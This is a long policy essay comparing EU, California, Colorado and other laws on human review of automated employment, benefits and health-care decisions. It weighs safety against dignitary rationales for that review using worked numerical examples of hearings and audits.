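Neither article does much about physical danger. If a delivery target makes riders jump red lights, having a human decide on suspensions doesn't protect them. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a study by the Technical University of Dresden in which German delivery riders had nearly one traffic accident a year on average. The Directive deals with physical danger in Article 12, which requires platforms to assess the risk of accidents and stress for their employed workers and forbids them to use the software in ways that put workers under undue pressure.

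### Three countries out of 27

The Directive required governments to write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch. Eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would miss the deadline. A month earlier, The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) had reported that no country had fully written the Directive into law. Some laws may have passed in between, or the two sources may have used different standards. On the day of the deadline the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

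The delay matters to a courier in Berlin, because a directive generally doesn't bind a private company until national law implements it. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are holding back in the hope that the EU will weaken the Directive. Employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

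Enforcement could be strong once the national laws exist. The consolidated text published by the European Union makes data protection authorities responsible for enforcing both articles on data protection matters. They can impose fines up to the GDPR's highest ceiling, €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### California's second look at a dismissal

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which applies from 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use the output for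 that purpose.

This check takes place before the employee learns of the decision, and she doesn't have to request it. The reviewer can block the use of the output but not the dismissal, because the employer may have other grounds for it. When the employer informs the employee of the decision, it must also tell her in a separate written notice that it relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can request a description of her own data that the system used.

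The Act doesn't require the employer to hear an employee's side before dismissing her or to reconsider afterwards, and the contact person only has to provide information.

The ban on sole reliance looks dignitary because it would apply even to a flawless system. The duty to corroborate is mainly about safety, because the reviewer has to check whether the output is right. The word "incomplete" might let the reviewer go slightly beyond checking accuracy. Suppose an attendance score correctly records that a warehouse worker missed six shifts but leaves out that her father was dying. A sympathetic reviewer could call that output incomplete, but would first have to learn about the father, and the Act doesn't require anyone to ask.

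The reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that the system used, or with other information such as personnel files, managers' evaluations and interviews with witnesses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis from June, describes a stricter earlier version of the bill that required an "independent investigation". The final text doesn't require the human to bring separate evidence, although TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that it does.

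Reviewing the same data can sometimes reveal an error. The committee mentions a company whose AI cameras penalised its van drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watches the footage will see the other car, while one who reads only the system's log of unsafe driving will confirm the mistake. Both have arguably used data that the employer "collected or used to produce" the output, so the employer could claim to have complied in either case.

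National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the statute doesn't define "primarily". Suppose software ranks 400 employees, and a manager dismisses the bottom 20 after glancing at their files. All 20 are entitled to a corroborated decision and a notice if he relied primarily on the ranking, but none is if it was one factor among several. The Court of Justice left a similar uncertainty in *SCHUFA* when it asked whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score.

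The Act makes the employer prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules. This helps the worker, who can't know what the manager was thinking. But the burden shifts only after someone shows that the employer used a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". Lawmakers removed "deactivation" from the other provisions but left it in this one, where one would expect "termination". Employers may therefore argue that they don't carry the burden in dismissal cases, although that would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

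The statute doesn't state its purpose. Its only formal finding is that the matter concerns the whole state, so that the Act also applies to cities with their own charters. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, gave both safety and dignitary reasons. He told the committee that no safeguards prevented machines from "unjustly or illegally" affecting workers' livelihoods, and that AI must remain a tool that humans control. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) describes the aim as human oversight "to prevent abuses". The unions and digital rights groups that supported the bill likewise wanted to prevent mistakes and to stop employers from outsourcing decisions about workers' lives to machines.

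The final text does more to ensure that someone checks the software's output than to ensure that a human makes the decision. If the software recommends a dismissal and a reviewer confirms it from the software's data, the reviewer has checked the output, but it is hard to see in what sense a human decided.

### Why the reviewer has to be a clinician

Some health care laws specify the profession of the human involved. California's SB 1120 and a 2026 Washington law require a clinician to decide or review an insurer's denial of care. Colorado's HB 26-1139, on AI in health insurance coverage decisions, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. California's AB 1979 concerns treatment, and bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, as PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports.

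Requiring the human to be a clinician suggests a safety rationale, because a licence matters much more for getting a medical question right than for giving a patient human attention, which a considerate clerk could also provide. The Platform Work Directive, by contrast, lets any human being suspend a courier.

A safety rule should also have some way of lapsing once the software does as well without the clinician, but a flat ban on replacing the clinician's judgment has none. The ban may exist because patients want a doctor to decide, regardless of the statistics. It may also exist to protect the profession, a purpose that Crootof and colleagues warn is easy to present as error correction.

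If the clinician must decide on every denial before it goes out, all patients benefit from her attention, including those too ill to complain. A patient who needs an operation next week may get the right answer too late if she reviews denials only on appeal.

Even a clinician who decides every case may have very little time for each. Suppose an insurer's software proposes 10,000 denials a month. At ten minutes a file, reviewing them takes about 1,667 hours, which requires eleven full-time clinicians. At two minutes a file, the insurer needs only two. A clinician decides every case either way, but the insurer saves nine salaries by rushing the reviews, and the clinician's signature makes a two-minute denial look like a considered medical judgment. An insurer's clinician also usually works from a file and has never met the patient, so she would learn that the patient refuses blood transfusions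 only if somebody had written it down.

### Colorado's appeal, before and after

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 24-205 in May 2024. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it was the first American law to impose broad duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI. It would have let people appeal an adverse decision to a human, but it never took effect. After a federal lawsuit challenged it, the state's attorney general confirmed that he wouldn't enforce it in the summer of 2026, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect on 30 June, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it.

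Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers technology that "materially influences" decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of a late version of the bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the organisation that used the technology must describe the technology's role to the person affected within 30 days of an adverse outcome. That person can then have mistakes in their personal data corrected and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

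Colorado's right to correct data would not help the woman whose ex-husband ran up debts in her name, because the debts really are hers. Reconsideration might help her, since a loan officer could decide to overlook the debts. Reconsideration would be useful to her even if the scoring system were extremely accurate, so it serves the weak form of the dignitary rationale.

The law doesn't support the strong form. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that people can't opt out of automated decisions. An organisation may let software decide first without anyone's consent, and a person can request a review only after an adverse outcome. Britain's Act of 2025 takes much the same approach.

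Colorado also removed much of the original law's safety provisions. The 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to manage the risks of their systems. The replacement concentrates on transparency, documentation and consumer rights, although developers must still tell deployers about a system's known limitations and how humans should review its output. A lender could therefore offer every refused applicant a human review without anyone checking whether its system refuses too many women.

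The legislature summarised the 2024 act as having "created consumer protections", and the state will enforce the new act as consumer law, treating a violation as a deceptive trade practice. Consumer protection can mean a safe product or a fair hearing, so it is consistent with either rationale. Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, and he must first give the organisation 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed. An applicant whom the lender refuses a review can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the act.

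Automatic review and review on request miss different people. Suppose a system wrongly recommends dismissing 100 employees. If a human checks every file, as in California, she might catch 40 of the mistakes. If employees have to request a review, as in Colorado, perhaps only 30 will do so, but the reviewer hears their explanations and might correct 20 of those mistakes. The Platform Work Directive provides for both. At the same rates, the automatic review would stop 40 dismissals, 18 of the remaining 60 employees would request a review, and 12 of them would succeed, so 52 mistakes would be corrected in all.

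### Whom does the reviewer protect?

Labour advocates have reason to worry that a human review requirement may serve the employer more than the worker. Under SB 947, the employer chooses the reviewer, who may be the manager who wants to dismiss the employee. The Act doesn't require the reviewer to have any training or independence. The reviewer's approval then appears in the notice as human confirmation of the case against the employee, and it may later help the employer defend the dismissal. Such a reviewer would be what Crootof and colleagues call a stand-in, a person whose presence shows that somebody has dealt with the worry about automation.

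Several amendments also made the Act less useful to workers. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) sets out the bill's successive versions. An earlier version let workers sue for damages themselves, but now only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. Workers could also have requested a copy of twelve months of their data, where they can now get only a description. The June version covered independent contractors and the deactivation of accounts, but the final one covers only employees, and its main rules no longer mention deactivation. Uber and Lyft were among the companies that opposed the bill.

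The penalty is $500 per violation, less than many employees earn in a week. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees when the state or a prosecutor sues, so a large employer that ignores the Act could owe much more. An employer that corroborates carelessly runs less risk, because the state would have to show that the employer's nominal review wasn't a real one.

On the other hand, California's union federation sponsored the bill, and its president, Lorena Gonzalez, welcomed the signing. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and the risk of litigation, so they probably did not see it mainly as a shield. Newsom had vetoed a broader version in October 2025, objecting in part to its "unfocused notification requirements". According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*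 (2026), that bill would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring. The unions may have accepted a weak check to avoid a second veto.

Even a weak human check can be better than none. The bill's supporters cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers, let it make final decisions without any human input. ResumeBuilder, which sells help with job applications, isn't the most reliable source for such a figure, but even a few per cent would mean a great many dismissals that no human had looked at.

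The Platform Work Directive gives workers more control over human oversight. Their representatives take part in evaluations and can request reviews on their behalf, and platforms can't fire the people who oversee the system for overriding it. But the manager who ends a courier's contract works for the platform, and the courier may not learn the reasons until the day she loses her account.

In California, a collective agreement can waive the whole Act if it does so explicitly, sets wages and working conditions, and includes its own protection from algorithmic management. A strong union could use this to win a hearing before any dismissal, which the Act doesn't provide. But because the Act doesn't define how much protection the agreement must offer, a weak union might waive the Act in return for a vague promise.

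### Text and stated purpose

| Provision | Who must act, and when | At whose request | Rationale of the text | Stated purpose | Do they diverge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10, evaluation | Competent staff, at least every two years | Nobody's | Safety | Equal treatment, and workers' lack of contact with a manager | Partly: evaluation gives the worker no such contact |
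| Platform Work Directive, Article 10, terminations | A human being, before the decision takes effect | Nobody's | Dignitary | The serious impact on the worker | Partly: the purpose fits either rationale |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A contact person, and a written reply within two weeks | The worker's or a representative's | Mostly dignitary | Letting workers discuss and challenge decisions | No |
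| California SB 947, ban on sole reliance | The employer, whenever it disciplines or dismisses | Nobody's | Dignitary | Human control of AI | No, but corroboration is enough to satisfy it |
| California SB 947, corroboration | A human whom the employer picks, before the notice | Nobody's | Mostly safety | Preventing abuse, and human control of AI | Yes, as to human control |
| Colorado SB 26-189, human review | The organisation that used the system, after an adverse outcome | The affected person's | Mostly dignitary | Consumer protection | Unclear: the purpose fits either rationale |
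| Colorado SB 26-189, correction of data | The organisation that used the system | The affected person's | Mostly safety | Consumer protection | No |

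## Where do the two rationales call for different rules, and can one law serve both?

Colorado's law offers human review to people who ask for it, while the Platform Work Directive also requires platforms to evaluate their systems as a whole. A hypothetical benefits agency illustrates the difference between these duties. Its software decides 100,000 claims a year, granting 80,000 and refusing 20,000. If 4% of the decisions in each group are wrong, it wrongly refuses 800 people and wrongly pays 3,200.

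Suppose the law lets every refused claimant ask for a human review, and 10% of them ask, whether or not the refusal was right. Reviewers then hear 2,000 people. The software wrongly refused 80 of them, and if reviewers correct three quarters of the errors they see, they correct 60. The other 740 wrong refusals stand, nearly all because the claimants didn't ask for a review. But everyone who asks gets a hearing, including the 1,920 people whom the software refused correctly.

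Suppose the law instead requires the agency to audit 1,000 randomly chosen decisions a year and to stop the software if the auditors find more than 60 errors. Auditors who recognise every error would normally find about 40, with a standard deviation (the typical variation between samples) of about 6. If a faulty update doubled the overall error rate to 8%, they would find about 80. Software still at 4% would exceed the limit by chance in about one audit in a thousand, while software at 8% would exceed it in about 99 in 100. The agency would almost certainly discover the fault, but almost nobody would get a hearing, because only about 200 of the audited decisions would be refusals and the auditors would work from the files.

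The audit could still miss a fault that affects only refusals. If the error rate for refusals doubled, the software would wrongly refuse another 800 people, but the error rate across all decisions would rise only from 4% to 4.8%. The auditors would find about 48 errors instead of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting refusals separately would help, because the auditors would then find about 16 errors instead of 8 among 200 refusals. An audit of refusals alone would show the fault clearly but miss wrong payments.

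### Who asks for a review

The number of errors that reviews correct depends heavily on who asks for a review. Throughout the table, 10% of correctly refused claimants ask, and only the share of wrongly refused claimants who ask varies.

| Share of wrongly refused claimants who ask | People heard | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,960 | 30 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 60 |
| 30% | 2,160 | 180 |
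| 100% | 2,720 | 600 |

People whom the software has wrongly refused may be more likely to object, because they know their own circumstances. But the software may make most of its mistakes about people with complicated lives, who may be too ill or busy to object in writing.

Groups can also differ widely around the same average. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) cites Reuben Binns's warning that review on request favours people who are already better off, because a successful challenge takes resources. Suppose half the refused claimants are used to official paperwork and 18% of them ask for review, while only 2% of the other half do. Reviewers still hear 2,000 people and correct 60 errors, but 54 are in the first half's cases and 6 in the second's.

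Binns also pointed out that people who wrongly receive a benefit have no reason to complain. Reviewers would therefore never hear about the 3,200 wrong payments, though the recipients may suffer badly if the agency demands the money back two years later. The auditors would find about 32 of these payments in their sample.

### Six differences

| Question | Review on request (dignitary) | Audit with a stop rule (safety) |
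|---|---|---|
| Who holds the claim? | Each refused claimant | Everyone the errors may harm, usually through a regulator |
| Can people waive it? | Yes, for their own case, if the choice is free | No |
| When must a human act? | While a reply can still help the claimant | As soon as possible after a fault begins |
| What skills does the human need? | Listening, judgment and authority over the result | Statistics, knowledge of the software and authority to stop it |
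| What counts as success? | Claimants get a real hearing and an answer | Errors and harm fall |
| What if the machine outperforms people? | The duty remains | Checks on single decisions may end, but the power to stop remains |

A claimant who doesn't want to discuss her illness with a stranger can decline a review without affecting anyone else. If she could opt out of the audit, the sample would no longer be random, and the auditors could miss a fault that mainly affected people who had opted out.

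The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which Lazcoz and de Hert discuss, gave examples of human review at different times. A human might have to validate a refusal of social security benefits before it takes effect, but could review a refused credit card application afterwards. Validating all 20,000 refusals at fifteen minutes each would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time officials, so cost alone is not a good reason for this agency to reject this requirement. If the officials caught three quarters of the errors, they would correct 600, ten times as many as under review on request.

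Reviewers would also make mistakes. If they wrongly overturned 2% of the 19,200 correct refusals, they would add 384 wrong payments. If automation bias also cut the share of wrong refusals they caught to 40%, they would correct only 320, and total errors would rise. The agency might still want reviewers, since wrongly refusing someone money for food is usually worse than wrongly paying.

An audit can also come too late. If the agency audits once a year, in December, a fault that began in January will already have affected nearly 100,000 decisions. Quarterly audits of 250 files each would find a fault sooner but less reliably, because a doubled error rate would produce only about 20 errors per audit instead of the usual 10. Weekly audits of 19 files would hardly ever reveal a doubling.

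Baum and Laux point out that whether a human can intervene before a decision takes effect matters more than the length of the delay. The agency could hold each week's refusals until someone had checked a sample, and release them only if the sample looked normal. The check would then protect the people in that batch as well as later claimants, though it would delay any appeal.

The difference in skills is greater than it looks, because experience with the software can make an auditor worse at judging it. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises a hospital's early-warning system for so long that its predictions shape her sense of which patients are in danger. Even when she overrides the system, she still thinks partly in its terms. An auditor who has learned from the agency's software what a suspicious claim looks like may likewise share its mistakes. A hearing officer can learn things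 from the claimant that the software did not have, but she may not know how to tell whether its error rate has changed.

The agency's reviewers change only 3% of the 2,000 refusals they reconsider. Someone counting errors would probably say that is too few corrections for so many reviews. Someone concerned with hearings would ask whether the reviewers read what claimants wrote, answered it and could have changed the result, which is harder to assess. Crootof and colleagues ask how anyone would measure an overseer's effect on rights, and note that writing rules is hard enough for a simple goal such as fewer deaths in train crashes.

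Suppose the software improves until only 0.2% of its decisions are wrong. It then wrongly refuses 40 people a year, of whom 4 ask for a review and 3 succeed. If reviewers wrongly overturn 2% of the correct refusals they see, they add about 40 wrong payments. The safety rationale now favours ending the reviews because they cause more errors than they correct, while the dignitary rationale favours keeping them for the 2,000 people who ask. The auditors would normally find only 2 errors in their sample but would still notice at once if an update pushed the error rate to 8%.

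### When a statute says only "human involvement"

If a statute required human involvement in benefit refusals without saying what the human is for, the agency could comply in three ways. It could give half-hour reviews to the 2,000 people who ask, which would take 1,000 hours a year. It could audit 1,000 files at the same pace, which would take 500. Or it could have a clerk look at every refusal for thirty seconds and sign it, which would take only 167. An agency under pressure to save money would choose the last option, even though the clerk would not hear from applicants and would catch almost no errors.

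The clerk can leave claimants worse off than if no human were involved. If the law follows the GDPR and guarantees a review only after a solely automated decision, her signature may end the 2,000 hearings and the 60 corrections they produced. Courts can refuse to count a token signature, but only if somebody challenges it. Lazcoz and de Hert observe that the GDPR gives people no right to learn about or reach the human whose involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. A refused claimant may therefore never find out that the agency's defence depends on a thirty-second glance.

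Regulators might try to expose such clerks by checking how often they disagree with the software. Green reports that several guidance documents treat a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the system too often. But a perfect reviewer at this agency would agree with 96% of refusals. If a regulator expected her to overturn 10%, she would have to reverse 2,000 refusals, at least 1,200 of them correct. A test meant to show that a human had really decided would therefore make the decisions less accurate.

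An agency that chose the audit would have the opposite problem. It might stop a faulty update within weeks, but software alone would still have made all 100,000 decisions. A claimant who thought the agency should treat a loan from her brother as debt rather than income could not make that argument to a person.

Courts also sometimes mix the two purposes. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. The court valued such tools for their accuracy but also required a warning about their possible errors and biases. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can't improve sentencing if it isn't allowed to change any sentence. The court wanted judges to use their discretion both to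 correct flawed predictions and to keep each sentence an individual judgment, and it gave them conflicting guidance about how far to rely on the score.

### Writing the job into the statute

Crootof and colleagues propose that lawmakers specify the human's role, and then regulate the people, the software and the organisation together. Where lawmakers can't agree on a role, they could require designers to state what they expect the human to do. A well-defended statement might bring lighter scrutiny, while a misleading one could lead to fines or a presumption of bad faith in court.

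They test the method on police use of facial recognition. If lawmakers mainly fear false arrests, they want someone to correct errors. The police would then need software that met a minimum standard of accuracy and that its makers had tested with the people who would intervene. Those people would need training, perhaps protection against dismissal, and a way to review the system's overall performance. Spelling out the job also shows its limits. Many critics of facial recognition fear that it gives the police too much power, and checking matches more carefully wouldn't change that.

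The statute could require the benefits agency to assign one official to hear claimants and reconsider their cases, and another to measure errors and stop the software. The clerk who spends thirty seconds on each case would not meet either requirement.

A job description isn't enough if the official has a reason not to do the job. Many American states require doctors and pharmacists to consult an algorithm before they prescribe or supply certain drugs, including opioids. The company behind it says its score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis. But according to Crootof and colleagues, a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. A benefits reviewer would face a milder version of this problem if her manager judged her by how much money she saved. So regulating the whole system, the second half of their proposal, matters at least as much as naming the role.

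Such regulation can be expensive, and Crootof and colleagues accept that a human in the loop will not always be worth it. They suggest that audits and performance standards could also correct errors, and that individual rights to contest decisions could protect dignity. These correspond closely to the agency's two rules. A legislature that names both purposes may therefore be able to serve them without requiring a human in every decision.

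### Proof before use

Under Green's proposal for proving that oversight works, researchers would first test how ordinary people work with the agency's software in a laboratory, then repeat the tests with real officials. If the results were good enough, the agency would publish its case for approval by the public or an elected body, and would keep monitoring its officials afterwards. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. A 2018 ordinance requires city departments to publish a report and get the City Council's approval before using such technology.

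This would put more responsibility on the people who choose the software. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the city's police chief and the companies behind the system all blamed the investigators. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible because they had put a poorly tested system into use. If they had needed to prove beforehand that officers could catch its mistakes, the public could have questioned the decision to use it before anyone was arrested.

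Under Green's proposal, whether software suits a decision also depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Suppose 90,000 of the agency's claims depend on a fixed income limit, and the other 10,000 on whether a household faces exceptional hardship. Trustworthy software could decide most of the income claims alone, but officials would decide the hardship claims unless rigorous research showed that software helped them. This would keep human judgment for the claims where the argument from individual justice most clearly supports it. But some income claims can still need a hearing, for example to settle whether a brother's loan counts as income.

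The weak point is how the law defines success. The agency's reviewers correct 60 errors a year, but if they wrongly overturn 4% of the correct refusals they see, they add about 77. A law that accepted only a lower error rate as proof of improvement would then end the hearings. Green allows the meaning of improvement to vary with the decision, so a legislature could treat a fair hearing as a benefit in itself. The law would have to state this explicitly, because an experiment that counts only errors wouldn't measure that benefit.

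### From a right to a duty

Lazcoz and de Hert write that Article 22's forerunner in the 1995 Directive was rarely enforced and easy to avoid, which supports doubts about relying on individuals to enforce human involvement. They propose treating human intervention less as a right of the affected person and more as part of the organisation's accountability. The GDPR already requires organisations to follow its principles and be able to show that they do. Under the proposal, the benefits agency would have to show that its officials helped it process data lawfully, fairly and accurately, and would use data protection impact assessments to check this throughout the system's life.

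Such a duty would help people who never ask for a review. The agency couldn't defend 720 unexamined wrong refusals by saying that nobody had complained, and it would have to look for wrong payments too. It would also have to justify the clerk's thirty-second checks by showing what they contributed.

The 1,920 people who asked to be heard after the software correctly refused them would gain much less. Lazcoz and de Hert recognise these people's interest, since they locate dignity in a person's ability to influence a decision, and they don't propose to abolish the right. But they consider accountability more important, and they judge whether an intervention is meaningful by whether it contributes to lawful, fair and accurate processing. An official who listened carefully and then confirmed a correct refusal might contribute nothing by that measure. The agency would also be assessing itself,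 which gives it a reason to judge generously.

A legislature doesn't have to choose between the two approaches, because a regulator can hold an organisation accountable for honouring individual rights. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, one of its violations was failing to put Article 22's safeguards for automated decisions in place. A benefits regulator could likewise fine the agency for not offering hearings, without waiting for a refused claimant to sue.

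### Dividing the work

Baum and Laux recommend layered oversight, drawing partly on Laux's earlier work on "institutionalised distrust". At the benefits agency, hearing officers would reconsider refusals, auditors would measure errors, and an inspector would check that the officers can change results and that the auditors would stop the software.

On the earlier assumptions, hearings and audits would together take about 1,500 hours a year, less than one full-time official's work. That seems manageable for an agency that decides 100,000 claims, but it depends on few people asking for a review. If all 20,000 refused claimants asked, the hearings alone would need five or six officials.

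Even with both layers, most of the errors go uncorrected. Of the 800 wrong refusals, the hearings correct 60 and the auditors find about 8, which leaves more than 730. To reach the rest, the agency has to find out why the errors happen. Suppose half of them come from one mistaken rule about irregular wages. The hearing officers would see that mistake in about 30 of the cases they corrected, and could report it to the auditors. The agency could then fix the rule and reopen the other affected cases, which would help hundreds of people who never asked for a hearing. The Platform Work Directive's duty to prevent repeat infringements partly provides for this.

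The software would need to accept different kinds of correction from different people. In Crootof and colleagues' example of a diagnostic algorithm, a doctor might report an error about one patient, the head of her practice might notice a pattern of errors, and the hospital might decide when to use the algorithm at all. A system that treated all three as a simple override would lose most of the information they could provide.

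A law based on this division should guarantee a hearing whenever a refusal has serious effects, whether or not a human signed it. An agency then couldn't avoid hearings by having a clerk spend thirty seconds signing each refusal. The law should also require audits however many people ask for reviews, since those who ask may be the people best able to look after themselves. The main danger is that auditors will assume claimants report serious errors, while hearing officers assume auditors have already found them.

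### The case for a vague law

Such a law may be harder to pass than to design. In a hypothetical parliament of 100 members, 40 believe that the agency owes every refused claimant a hearing, 35 care only about reducing errors, and 25 want no new rules. A bill that named dignity as its purpose would fail by 40 votes to 60, and one that named safety would fail by 35 to 65. A bill that required "appropriate human oversight" without stating a reason could pass with 75 votes. Claimants may well be better off with that vague law than with none.

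Mixed purposes can also make a law harder to evade. If the law rested only on safety, the agency could end the hearings by proving that its reviewers made more mistakes than they corrected. Arguing that people no longer minded machine judgment could have the same effect if the law rested only on the idea that such judgment is insulting. A law with both purposes still has one justification if the other fails, which is useful when nobody can be sure how fast software will improve or how attitudes will change. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to name the human's role, but they accept that one person often fills several roles at once.

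The protections overlap, because hearings can reveal a rise in errors even without an audit. If wrong refusals doubled and people kept asking for hearings at the same rate, the agency's reviewers would correct 120 errors instead of 60, and anyone counting would notice that something was wrong. But hearings are least effective at revealing errors that affect the people who most need this protection. If all 800 extra errors fell on the half of claimants among whom only 2% ask for a hearing, corrections would rise only from 60 to 72, which could be chance.

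These are good arguments for a law with more than one purpose, but they don't show that its duties should be vague. The 75 members could vote for a bill that required both hearings and audits without agreeing on why either mattered. That bill would be harder to pass than a vague one, because specific duties cost money. The 35 members who care about errors might refuse to pay for 2,000 hearings that correct only 60 errors. They could accept "appropriate human oversight" because it might never require those hearings.

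How much a vague law protects claimants depends on regulators and courts. The words "solely automated" achieved little for two decades in the 1995 Directive, but since the GDPR took effect, regulators and courts have made them considerably more demanding than a literal reading would suggest. Lawmakers who choose vague wording rely on someone to enforce the stricter reading later, and if nobody does, most of the harm falls on refused claimants.

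Even a bill that lists specific duties only postpones the disagreement about its purpose. When its error rate falls to 0.2%, the agency will ask to stop the hearings, and a court would find no guidance on how to respond in a statute that listed the duties without giving reasons. Parliament could provide for a separate vote on each duty after, say, five years, when members would have to decide whether hearings that correct 3 errors a year are still worth holding.
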